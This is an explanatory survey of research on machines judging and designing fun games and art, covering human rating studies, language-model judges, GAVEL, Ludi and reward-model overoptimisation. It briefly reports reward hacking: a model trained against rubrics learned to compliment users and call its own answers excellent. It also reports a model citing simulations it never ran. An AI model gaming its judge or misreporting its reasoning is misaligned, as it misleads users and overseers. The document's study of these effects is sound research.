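These ratings are about how fun a game looks, but someone who asks for a fun game wants one that is fun to play. The researchers had another 302 people play 40 of the games, plus noughts and crosses, against each other, one round of each. The split-half figure for these 41 games was 0.69 before play and 0.49 among people who had just played. Length mattered more to the players' ratings than to those of people who only read the rules, while balance and the reward for thinking mattered less. Part of the extra disagreement may come from the particular match, since players who won a lopsided game tended to rate it somewhat higher. People who only watched a match hardly agreed, with a figure of 0.07, but they didn't have to spend a minute thinking before they answered.

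An exploratory analysis still gives some evidence that the first impressions were related to whether players chose to keep playing. Players could offer each other a draw, and they rejected 59 of the 142 offers. They were more willing to play on when other people had rated the game as fun, even if their chances of winning were slightly worse.

### Language models as judges of fun

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 484 people's answers with those of language models given the same games and nearly the same instructions. The researchers left "fun" undefined for both groups because deciding what makes a game fun was part of the test. Three models, including GPT-4, answered either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. Six others were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Each model rated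 each game 20 times, to match the number of human raters per game.

Models that answered immediately matched people's fun ratings poorly. Reasoning models generally did better, but unevenly, and the more advanced ones did not consistently match people's ratings more closely. Most models also failed to reproduce the two-peaked ratings, although GPT-5 did so for one game.

The payoff estimates suggest one reason why a more capable model might be a worse judge of fun. From GPT-4 to o3, the estimates from OpenAI's models came closer both to the results of perfect play and to people's estimates. GPT-5's estimates were closer still to perfect play but further from people's. A beginner's enjoyment depends on how a game looks to a beginner, so a model that judges the game by how perfect play would turn out may misjudge its appeal. Consistent with this explanation, Collins and colleagues found that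 measures taken from a stronger simulated player, which looked about five moves ahead, predicted fun ratings less well than those from the simulated novice.

The researchers used o3 to identify which factors appeared in the models' written reasoning about fun. Across the six models whose reasoning they could read, strategic richness appeared in 98 to 100 percent of answers, challenge in 96 to 100 percent, length in 53 to 91 percent, balance in 48 to 86 percent, and novelty in 48 to 74 percent. Balance was the most useful of the three measures for predicting people's ratings, so a model that overlooks it leaves out important information. But a model can mention a factor without giving it the right weight, and o3 may have misclassified some answers.

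The reasoning models mostly judged games by comparing them with familiar ones. They did this in at least 94 percent of their answers about fun, but worked through sequences of moves in only 11 to 41 percent. One game was four in a row on a board four squares high and nine wide, where players can put a piece on any empty square. In one answer, DeepSeek R1 compared it with Connect 4 and wrongly reasoned as if the pieces stacked up in columns. It also cited simulations that its written reasoning did not contain. It gave the game 38 out of 100, while people gave it an average of 52.8.

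This test was demanding in some ways. The question was how fun the game is, so a model could give a defensible answer that didn't match the average novice's. The models also saw no examples of people's ratings. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the results are better evidence of how hard the task is than of what current models can do.

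### Experts and artistic merit

Hume's standard of taste relied on experienced critics, so it matters whether experts agree with one another more than other people do. *Warm, lively, rough?* compared art history students with psychology students, who scored about a third as high on art knowledge. The study measured how much of each group's judgements was private, using the same index as Leder and colleagues. This index has no sound test of statistical significance, so the researchers treated any differences as descriptive only.

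Even a clear result in the experts' favour would need careful interpretation. Students who share teachers and textbooks may agree because they have learned the same preferences. Experts might also agree closely with one another while the public agrees on something else.

Agreement is also different from merit. Kalonaris and Jordanous (2018) point out in *Computational Music Aesthetics* that a system that averages its users' preferences ends up with the majority's taste, which may be undesirable in art. They see high aesthetic value in some music that breaks most people's idea of beautiful music, such as John Cage's *4'33"* (a few minutes of silence) and Japanoise (a genre built from feedback, distortion and ear-splitting sound). They argue that an evaluation of *4'33"* would have to consider the intention behind the silence and the setting of the performance, because the sound alone offers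 so little to judge.

A panel of ordinary listeners would probably agree that Japanoise is unpleasant, and their average rating might be extremely reliable. A machine could use their ratings to make music those listeners enjoy. A panel of noise fans might be just as consistent and give the machine the opposite target, but neither panel's reliability would show which music is better.

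## Experiments that optimise a hand-written measure

A few hundred people can rate a hundred works, but a search program may go through thousands in a day, so it needs a score that a computer can calculate by itself. In the oldest approach, someone decides what makes a shape beautiful or a game fun, writes the idea as a formula, and looks for works that score well. In evolutionary programs, which make random changes to their candidates and keep the best, this score is called the fitness function.

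### Formulas for beauty and fun

The mathematician George Birkhoff published the best-known early formula in *Aesthetic Measure* (1933):

M = O / C

Birkhoff measured a work's aesthetic value as M = O/C, where O is its order and C is its complexity. A polygon's complexity is the number of distinct straight lines that contain its sides. It gains points of order for symmetry, balance, and horizontal or vertical sides, and loses points for awkward features. A square resting on one side has an order of 6 and a complexity of 4, so it scores 1.5. Any other rectangle has one less point of order because a quarter turn changes how it looks, so it scores 1.25. Birkhoff ranked 90 polygons this way, and the square came first.

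Anyone can calculate Birkhoff's measure, but he chose the point values and decided to divide order by complexity. The psychologist Hans Eysenck later proposed multiplying them instead. Suppose two patterns both have an order of 6, but one has a complexity of 4 and the other 8. Dividing gives 1.5 and 0.75, while multiplying gives 24 and 48. The two formulas rank the patterns in opposite orders, and only people's reactions to the patterns could settle which is better.

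The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that fun comes from a change in the observer. Someone who notices a pattern can store the same experience in less space, and the fun is the space saved:

fun = C_before(*h*) − C_after(*h*)

Here *h* is everything the observer has perceived so far, and C is the number of bits the observer needs to store it, measured before and after learning something. For example, a tune might take 8,000 bits to store note by note. A listener who realises that the second half repeats the first needs only about 4,000, so the fun is 4,000 bits. Random notes take 8,000 bits however long anyone listens, so the fun is zero. One note repeated takes almost no bits from the start, so the fun is also close to zero.

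This is close to Koster's idea that players enjoy mastering a pattern, and it explains why a tune can delight one listener and bore another who already knows it. But it predicts fun too often. For example, a clerk who works out how a company numbers its invoices can suddenly store thousands of invoice numbers in one line, but may not enjoy doing so.

The formula also depends on how well the observer compresses. Ideal compression would replace the data with the shortest program that prints it, but no algorithm can find the length of that program in every case. If one could, a program far shorter than a million bits could use it to go through all possible strings in order and print the first one that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

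Researchers therefore use practical compressors, such as a zip program or a neural network that predicts what comes next. Better predictions reduce the number of bits needed to record what actually happens. These compressors miss many patterns. A zip program finds no pattern in the digits of pi, although a short program can print any number of them. People miss that pattern too, so even an ideal compressor would be the wrong tool for predicting human fun. The program would need to detect roughly the patterns people notice, and nobody has a formula for that.

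### Games that a program can learn

*The Quest for Content* (Zamorano, Cetina and Sarro, 2023) reviews 118 papers on programs that search for game content. Some of the fitness functions are calculated from the content itself, like Birkhoff's formula. Others use simulated players, and a few use real players' opinions or behaviour. Togelius, Nelson and Liapis, in *Characteristics of Generatable Games*, think that properly evaluating a complete game almost certainly requires playing it.

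In 2008 Julian Togelius and Schmidhuber ran an early experiment of this kind, using learning as the measure of fun. Their program searched a restricted set of rules for grid-based games like *Pac-Man*. *Evolving Game Skill-Depth using General Video Game AI Agents* (Liu, Togelius and colleagues, 2017) describes the search as a simple hill-climber, which changes a candidate slightly and keeps the change if the score doesn't fall. A game's score depended on how quickly a second program learned to play it. Games that it learned too quickly or too slowly scored lower than those in between.

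This is a reasonable translation of Koster's theory, but the learner was not much like a person. Togelius and colleagues point out that such a program improves by small adjustments, much as a driver gets smoother with practice. People also pick up rules of thumb that they can name and share, such as the poker player's "never draw to an inside straight". A game could have an ideal learning curve for the program without giving people any rules of this kind to learn.

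### Ludi and Yavalath

The most successful early system was Ludi, which Cameron Browne built to invent board games. It works in four steps:

1. **Describe.** Ludi writes the rules of each game as nested expressions made of small units, such as a hexagonal board or a win for four in a row. Browne called these units ludemes.
2. **Breed.** Starting from existing games, Ludi picks parents, combines their rules, makes random changes, and throws out rule sets that make no sense.
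3. **Play.** A general game-playing program, which can play anything written in the rule language, plays the new game against itself.
4. **Score.** Ludi measures the game against a set of criteria and adds up the results, giving some more weight than others.

Browne listed 57 criteria. Some concern the rules and equipment, and others concern what happens in play (Rossato, Bombardelli and Tavares, *Evolutionary Tabletop Game Design*, 2023). A game can lose marks for ending in too many draws, lasting too long, or favouring whoever moves first. "Drama" measures whether a player who is behind can still recover, and another criterion counts how often the lead changes. According to Liu and colleagues, the formula drew on data from dozens of people playing different board games, so it was not based only on Browne's opinion.

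Ludi produced 1,389 new games, of which 19, or 1.4 percent, survived as playable. One was *Yavalath*, in which players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses. These two rules allow a surprising tactic. Suppose White holds the first, second and fourth cells of a line and is about to fill the gap and win. Black has to take the gap, and loses if that move makes three in a row in another direction.

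A publisher sold *Yavalath* as a boxed game. Cook reported in *A Vision For Continuous Automated Game Design* (2017) that it ranked 3,637th of more than 90,000 games on BoardGameGeek, a website where players rate games, and 104th among abstract games. This is good evidence that a search guided by a written measure can find a game people like, but it is only one game. In 2017, Liu and colleagues thought Browne's system, Ludi, was perhaps the only one to have produced a game good enough to sell on its own. They credited this partly to the narrow range of simple board games it searched.

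### GAVEL

*GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) returned to board games with a language model and Ludii, a larger successor to Ludi's rule language that can express more than 1,000 existing games. The researchers trained the model on 574 of these games by hiding one expression in the rules and having the model fill it in. GAVEL makes a new game by deleting an expression from an old one and letting the model write a replacement. The search starts from 14 games left out of the training, because the model might otherwise restore the missing expression from memory.

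GAVEL sorts games by their features into a grid of 1,600 cells, and a new game only has to score higher than the game already in its cell. A search that kept only the highest-scoring games overall could easily fill up with near-copies of one game.

The fitness function begins with cheap checks that a game either passes or fails:

1. If the rules contain an error and will not compile, the game gets −3.
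2. If they compile but nobody can play, for instance because the pieces have no moves, it gets −2.
3. Programs that move at random play the game 100 times. If one player wins far more often than the other (a gap of more than 50 percentage points), or if players have a choice of moves in fewer than half the positions, the game gets −1.

A game that passes all three goes on to a slower test. Programs that search ahead, with a quarter of a second per move, play it ten times. Any match that reaches 50 moves per player stops there and counts as a draw. From these matches, and ten more against a random player, GAVEL calculates six scores between 0 and 1:

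- **Balance:** how close the players' win rates are.
- **Decisiveness:** the share of matches that are not draws.
- **Completion:** the share of matches that reach an end.
- **Agency:** the share of turns on which the player has more than one legal move.
- **Coverage:** the share of the board that the pieces use.
- **Strategic depth:** how often the program that searches ahead beats the random one.

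The final fitness is the harmonic mean of the six. For *n* scores, it is

*n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ)

A single low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than it reduces an ordinary average. A game that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 2.8/4, or 0.70, but a harmonic mean of 4/(1.11 + 1.11 + 1.11 + 10), or 0.30. A game that scores 0.5 on everything has a lower average but a higher harmonic mean. The harmonic mean usually gives the better ranking, since using the whole board does not much improve a game that one side almost always wins.

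GAVEL ran three times and generated up to 4,500 games each time. On average, 118 cells held a game that passed all the checks, and 107 held one that scored above 0.5. Taking 4,500 samples from the same model without the evolutionary search filled only 83 cells with games scoring above 0.5, and GPT-4o filled 81. GAVEL also filled about 22 cells with high-scoring games of types that no existing Ludii game covers. The alternatives filled fewer of these cells, but with only three runs the difference could be chance.

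The researchers then asked experts to try some of the high-scoring games. One favourite was a descendant of *Yavalath* in which five in a row wins, four in a row loses, and players capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. The search found interesting games, but people still had to pick them out. Todd and colleagues describe their scores as minimal criteria, and say that meeting them is far from enough to show that a game is interesting. The model often adds equipment that no rule uses, such as dice, and the scores don't penalise this.

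Some good games also score badly. A match of Go on a full-size board usually lasts well over 50 moves per player, so nearly every match would count as an unfinished draw. GAVEL raises scores of zero to 0.01 before taking the mean. A game with 0.01 for both decisiveness and completion would get a total of only 6/(4 + 200), or about 0.03, even with perfect scores on the other four measures. The researchers acknowledge that the move limit excludes many potentially interesting games, but they keep it because longer matches would make the search too slow.

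### High scores for bad games

*Risk*, the board game of world conquest, did even worse when Rossato and colleagues tried to improve it. They took seven of Browne's criteria, chose an ideal value for each, and scored every variant by its total distance from the ideals:

fitness = Σ |*vᵢ* − *oᵢ*|

Here *vᵢ* is the variant's value on criterion *i* and *oᵢ* is the ideal value, so a lower score is better. The ideals included a match length of 24 turns and about 50 possible moves per turn. The search could change the map and a few rules, and simple programs played the matches.

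The best variant scored 0.78. *Risk* itself, in the simplified two-player version the programs played, scored 4.50, largely because only about 6 percent of its matches finished within the turn limit. The search shrank the map, which is the quickest way to shorten a match and reduce the number of moves. The real map has 42 territories, but the winning maps across 3,250 runs of the search had an average of 3.4, and some had only two.

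The researchers call the smallest games nearly trivial. A two-territory map from their longest run scored 0.93, better than the 1.42 of a seven-territory map from their shortest run (lower is better), so far more searching produced a simpler game. This looks like over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy measure so far that its score improves while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse. Only one of the researchers tried the games, but the problem with a conquest game on two territories is obvious without a large panel of testers.

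A measure can also fail when it tracks something players want. Most designers like games to have skill depth, meaning that better players get better results. Liu and colleagues estimated this for a simple spaceship duel by checking how often a program that plans ahead beat one that only spins and shoots. They tested all 14,400 combinations of five settings, including the speed of the missiles and the penalty for firing one. The planning program had a perfect record in all but just over 5,000 versions, so thousands tied for the top score, and the measure gave no way to tell which of those were worth playing.

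Kunanusont, Gaina and colleagues (2017), in *The N-Tuple Bandit Evolutionary Algorithm for Automatic Game Improvement*, used a stricter version. They added black holes and new weapons to the duel, which gave it 30 settings, and had a weak, a medium and a strong program each play it against a built-in opponent. If *T* is the margin by which a program beats that opponent, with a large bonus for winning, then

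fitness = min(*T*_strong − *T*_medium, *T*_medium − *T*_weak)

A game scores well only if both gaps are large. Three search algorithms each produced 50 games. The researchers then asked two people to play the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring game from each algorithm, without telling them the scores.

Both testers disliked two of the three top-scoring games. In one, huge overlapping black holes made it almost impossible to move. In the other, the opponent did nothing. A better program presumably hits a motionless target more often, so the gaps between the programs can still be large. But one tester found the game terrible and the other boring. Both thought it improved when the researchers replaced the opponent with one that fought back.

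Each tester's favourite was one of the three lowest-scoring games, although both ranked the third algorithm's top game second. On a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), the top-scoring games placed 3.7 on average and the lowest-scoring ones 3.3, so a high score did not help predict what these two testers would like. The testers barely agreed with each other, since one ranked the other's favourite last, and the study is far too small to show that the measure is useless in general. It does show that a game can separate good programs from bad ones and still be miserable for a person to play.

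### Judging the designer as well as the games

Michael Cook, who has spent years building automated game designers, thinks researchers worry too much about whether the games are good. In the 2017 paper, Cook argues that how people feel about such a system is "just as important as whether it produces good games". Earlier versions of Cook's system ANGELINA entered game-making contests and wrote commentaries on their own work, but each run started almost from nothing and stopped when the game was done, so the hundredth game was made in much the same way as the first. Cook planned a version that would work continuously, drop ideas and return to them weeks later, and let people follow its development as they might follow an artist's.

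*Puck* (Cook, 2022) describes a system that runs slowly on its owner's computer, invents small board games and puzzles, and never deletes one. Cook would be pleased if the games were good but says this is not the main aim. Cook would rather have a system with bad opinions that does interesting things with them.

Puck still needs a hand-written score to choose which games to test further. The score measures whether stronger programs win more often, whether the first player has an unfair advantage, whether players can make progress, and how many different positions occur. Cook capped some of these measures so that Puck would not try to increase them without limit. Cook chose to show *Antitrust*, a game in which players fill a board with pieces, any line of four disappears, and whoever has the most pieces at the end wins. It had Puck's third-highest score at the time, but Cook thought the two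 games that scored higher were worse.

The opposite mistake occurred when ANGELINA designed levels for *Before Venturing Forth*, a game in which at least one adventurer has to escape alive. Nothing limited the number of adventurers, so in some levels the way to win was to sacrifice part of the team. Cook liked this twist but called it serendipity, because the system could not recognise that it had found something interesting.

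Cook's argument is persuasive about what makes an artist interesting, but it is less relevant to a person who asks for a fun game to play tonight and doesn't care how the designer has grown. Even for that person, it is useful that Puck keeps everything. A good game that scores too low today can be found later with a better measure, whereas an ordinary evolutionary search would have discarded it.

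### Programs that write whole games

Ludi and GAVEL only write rules for a fixed game engine. By 2026, language models were writing complete video games, with code, graphics and controls. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *Saltline*, a shooter that runs in a web browser. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version from one prompt in about eight hours, with no human feedback.

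Researchers now test this ability with benchmarks, which give many models the same tasks and score the results. In GameCraft-Bench, each system has to build 140 complete games. The benchmark replays recorded input in each finished game, and a language model judge grades what happens against a hidden list of requirements. Most systems were better at making rules that work than at giving players enough to do with them. The best system in the survey, built on GPT-6 Astra, scored 76 out of 100 overall, with 85 for core mechanics and 69 for depth of content. All but the few lowest-scoring systems showed a similar gap of ten points or more.

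CEGame-Bench is harder to satisfy because a game passes only if a program can play it using the ordinary controls. The games reached their ending in just 16 percent of runs, but the tasks were possible, since engineers working with coding agents made games that scored close to the maximum.

In these tests, "works" can mean several different things. One test in the JAMER benchmark passes a project if it runs for 30 seconds without any input. In another experiment, about 80 percent of the actions written for text adventures compiled, but only 60 percent did what they were supposed to do. Even simple automatic checks can mislead. The Mage benchmark compares the rules in a game's code with a reference list, and the models whose games ran most often scored about 0.12. A blank answer would get the same score, because 3 of the 26 reference games have an empty list, which a blank answer matches perfectly.

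Some questions about a game are much easier to automate than others:

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the game run? | A program that launches it |
| Can a player win? | A program that reaches the ending (if it fails, the game may still be winnable) |
| Do the rules do what the request said? | Mostly, checks on the game's internal state |
| Is it fair, and does skill pay off? | Simulated players, for players of their own strength |
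| Does it look good? | A model judge, roughly |
| Is it fun? | The people it is for, once they have played it |

The rows about rules and looks have some direct support. In the SWE-Game study, people labelled whether particular features of 100 machine-written games worked. Automatic checks matched those labels with 93 percent accuracy, giving working and broken features equal weight, while a model that watched video of the games reached 78 percent. Model judges did better on presentation. Their scores for 200 clips of play had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings, although people were rating the clips, not games they had played.

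There is much less evidence that any automatic score measures fun. Mortar, a system that invents rules and builds games from them, scores a game higher when stronger programs reliably beat weaker ones at it. When 14 people compared three pairs of its games, they agreed with its ranking on two pairs and reversed it on the third, but random guessing would match the ranking on at least two pairs half the time.

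PlayCraft, another 2026 system, revives the idea Togelius and Schmidhuber tried in 2008. One program plays a browser game, and another rewrites the game's code to give players more chance to improve. After three rounds, the playing program's gain from practice rose from 12 points to 34. According to Luo and colleagues, nobody has tested whether people find the rewritten games more engaging.

The clearest warning comes from 3D GameDev Arena, in which machine-written games are scored on whether they function. People also vote between pairs of the games without knowing which system made which. Two systems had almost the same score for function, 59.8 and 59.4, but their ratings from the votes were 26 and 69 respectively.

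## Experiments that learn the target from people

When players voted, they preferred one of two game-making systems that an automatic score had rated equal. Researchers can also train a model to predict such votes and use its predictions as the score. People can judge whether a game is fun even if they can't define fun, and a machine can learn from their judgements. This is the main reply to the argument that a machine asked for a fun game has no task.

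### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the best-known early demonstration. They worked with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and wanted it to do backflips. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to see how to write a formula that rewards one in terms of the robot's positions and speeds. The researchers used comparisons instead:

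1. Hopper moves around, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of clip the person picks.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts Hopper's behaviour to earn higher scores from the reward model.
5. The new behaviour supplies new clips to compare, and the cycle continues.

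After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do another. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it. Their own judgment is good enough evidence for a backflip, but it would be weak evidence for a subtle quality. They also tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks that have a written score, which they hid from the program. With 700 comparisons, mostly from contractors, the method did nearly as well as training on the real score.

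Unlike marks out of ten, comparisons don't depend on how generous a player is. A generous player might give every game two points more than a strict player would, but that raises both scores in a pair equally, so it can't change which game wins. Christiano and colleagues also found that people were much more consistent at comparing clips than at scoring them.

Short clips can leave out information needed to judge a behavior, though. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes an attempt to teach the Hopper robot a double backflip. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed, because no single moment shows how many times the robot has turned. A model that also used the preceding movements succeeded with 300 comparisons. A judge of games also needs to know what came before, since the same boss fight can be thrilling or tedious depending on how the player spent the previous hour.

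### Turning choices into scores

The reward model has to turn "this one is better" into numbers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each work has a score *r*, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If people prefer A with probability *p*, the gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, when three in four people prefer A, about 2.20 when nine in ten do, and zero when the votes split evenly.

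The reward model's penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. If the model gave A a probability of 0.75, the penalty is 0.29 when the person picks A and 1.39 when the person picks B. Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce the total penalty over all the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so that a careless click wouldn't distort the scores too much.

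The formula makes the strong assumption that gaps in score add up. If three in four people prefer A to B, and three in four prefer B to C, the gaps total 2.20, so nine in ten people should prefer A to C. But a group could prefer a puzzle game to a racing game, the racing game to a fighting game, and the fighting game to the puzzle game. If each majority is the same size, the formula fits best when all three games have the same score.

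### An audience that disagrees

Giving each work a single score also hides disagreement. Suppose that half of an audience prefers game A to game B nine times in ten, and the other half prefers B just as strongly. Each game wins half the votes, so the reward model learns to score them equally, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

The pooled score can also be highest for a game that is nobody's favourite. Suppose each half of the audience scores its preferred game, A or B, at 1.1 and the other at −1.1, which gives the nine-in-ten preference. Both halves score a third game, C, at 0.5. People who prefer B then choose C over A 83 percent of the time, and people who prefer A do so 35 percent of the time, so C beats A with 59 percent of the votes. It beats B by the same margin. C is a sensible choice if the machine has to give everyone the same game. If it could make a different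 game for each player, it would need to know who prefers which game, and the pooled score doesn't include that information.

Some evidence suggests that this affects real reward models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of language models' answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and model judges matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because when two answers are about equally good, the difference between their average ratings is mostly noise. But a model that learns one score for everybody also can't represent how raters differ. Researchers could give the model information about the rater as well as the work, which amounts to naming the audience.

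### Learning from games that people invented

A program can also learn from examples that no one has judged. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invent a one-player game. The researchers collected 98 usable games, many of which involved throwing balls into a bin or stacking blocks. They translated the games into short programs by hand, then made many worse versions by randomly replacing parts of them.

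They described each game with 89 numbers, such as the size of the program and how closely its parts are related. A game's score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈₉*x*₈₉

The computer chose the weights to make the original games score higher than the corrupted ones, without any data on which games were fun. An evolutionary search then used the score to write new games, sorting them into a grid much as GAVEL did with board games. Half of the 2,000 games it kept scored higher than the median human-made game.

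The researchers had 100 people rate games without knowing where they came from. Each person rated three human games, three machine games from cells of the grid that also contained a human game, and three from cells that did not. Machine games that shared a cell with a human game were rated about as fun as the human games (estimated difference 0.14, standard error 0.27). The other machine games were rated clearly less fun, by 1.02, and less human-like, by 1.40. One of these combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, two activities that had little to do with each other.

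A higher score also predicted that people would find a game more fun, even after the researchers controlled for which of the three groups the game belonged to. This is impressive because the score was based only on telling real games from damaged ones. The evidence is weaker than a test on only new games would provide, because the human-designed games that people rated came from the same collection used to set the weights. The raters also didn't agree much with one another.

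Games with higher scores tended to get lower ratings for creativity. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the score favours the most typical games in the collection. Rewarding resemblance to existing games can steer a search away from nonsense, but it will also steer the search away from a game like *Yavalath*, whose central rule was unusual when Ludi found it.

### Pictures and stories

Image generators can produce many pictures from one prompt, so users supply comparisons when they choose one. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain and colleagues (2023) built a website where people typed prompts and chose between pairs of pictures. They gathered more than half a million choices and trained a model called PickScore to predict them. PickScore was right 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for people guessing the same users' choices and 56.8 percent for an older predictor of how attractive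 a picture looks.

PickScore therefore predicts users' preferences slightly better than a person does, although neither is very good at it. The women in Vienna who tried to guess other people's taste in abstract art had similar trouble. A model given only the prompt and the pictures has no information about a particular user's tastes, such as a dislike of purple.

The results for stories are similar. *LitBench* (Fein and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model judge without special training, agreed with the readers on 73 percent of the test pairs. Reward models trained on about 44,000 other pairs agreed on 78 percent. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with much stronger models, but the comparison still shows that a model can learn a pattern from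 readers' votes that this judge had not already picked up.

#### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a judge to apply. The criteria for a ghost story might be that the setting is vivid, the fear builds, and the ending avoids explaining too much. A model judge scores each draft against the list, and the total becomes the reward. Rubrics save people from comparing thousands of drafts, and they can differ from one request to the next.

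A good rubric still uses words like "vivid", which need taste to apply, so writing one is different from writing the rules of taste that Sibley thought impossible. The judge can use the rubric to decide what to look for, but still needs taste, or an imitation of it, to decide whether the work has those qualities.

Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They built more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples. Its scores on a set of open-ended tests, including creative writing, rose by 5.2 percent, which put it 2.4 percent ahead of DeepSeek-V3, a model more than twenty times its size. During training, the model learned to raise its scores by complimenting the user and calling its own answers excellent, so the researchers had to add a rubric that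 penalized both. Model judges did most of the grading in both training and testing, so the improvement is better evidence that the model learned what such judges reward than that readers would enjoy its stories more.

A machine can learn a judge's preferences even without seeing the criteria. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a limited number of scores from a model judge with a hidden rubric. Each agent wrote instructions for producing works, saw how the judge scored the results, and revised the instructions. Agents generally did better when they could request more scores. Claude Fable 5 did best when the limit was low but stopped improving at the highest limit. An illustrator does something similar when working for an art director who can't explain what makes a good cover. The agents' task was easier in one respect, because their judge had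 a fixed rubric to discover.

### Pushing a learned score too far

A reward model makes mistakes, and optimisation tends to find them. We can treat each work's score as its real quality plus the model's error. If quality and error are unrelated and follow bell curves of equal width, a work that scores 4 points above average has an expected quality only 2 points above average, and the other 2 points are expected error. Quality still rises with the score in this example. It starts to fall when the search reaches kinds of work that the model knows little about, where the errors can be much larger.

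Christiano and colleagues had this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game *Pong*, their program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the ball in play forever. The early comparisons didn't cover a player that never missed. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped, because people could then judge the odd behaviour as it appeared.

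Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more verdicts than people could give, so a large reward model played the part of the public. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. One way to do this is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The real gain, as the large model measured it, closely followed

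gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection moves from ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain rises, peaks when *d* = α/(2β), and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gain would peak when choosing from about 148 answers. Choosing from 24 million would reduce the gain to zero, although the smaller model's score would still be rising. With reinforcement learning, the gain followed a slightly different curve but also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the decline.

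In practice, developers can use an imperfect judge if they stop optimizing against it in time. They need occasional new judgments from people to know when to stop, because they can't tell from the score alone.

#### Judges swayed by length

Some errors are easy to exploit because they involve surface features. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) studied a popular test in which a model judge compares two answers to the same request. They asked one version of GPT-4 to be either concise or wordy and compared those answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers won 22.9 percent of the comparisons, and the wordy answers won 64.3 percent. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6 percent.

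Longer answers are sometimes better, so not all of the original difference was a mistake. But a system trained against this judge could win many comparisons just by writing more. The requests were mostly practical, and the danger is probably greater in fiction, where a short story can easily be better than a long one. Correcting for length also doesn't address other habits that impress a judge, such as ornate imagery.

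A judge can also drift if it learns alongside the system it judges. In a note about AI and taste, anruigu (2026) imagines one model making memes while another scores them, with no people involved. The judge begins to favour absurdity and random combinations of words because these are easy to spot, and the generator supplies more of them. Eventually the two models agree perfectly about memes that no person finds funny. This is a thought experiment, but what happened in *Pong* makes it plausible. As a remedy, similar to the one for *Pong*, anruigu suggests periodically retraining the models on what people actually laugh at.

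### Outputs that grow alike

Even an accurate reward model can make a machine's work monotonous. Suppose that a language model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a thief, and that readers prefer the river 55 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap is only 0.20. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the behaviour that does best under this combination is

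new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, the river becomes *e*^(0.20/0.05), or about 55, times as likely as the thief. The model then writes about rivers 98 percent of the time, although 45 percent of readers would have preferred the thief.

Jiang and colleagues found that a language model often gives similar answers when it receives the same open-ended request repeatedly. They gave more than 70 models 100 such requests, including "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an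 average similarity above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The researchers couldn't determine the cause. Preference training might contribute, but so might shared training data or training on text written by other models.

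Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures overstate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

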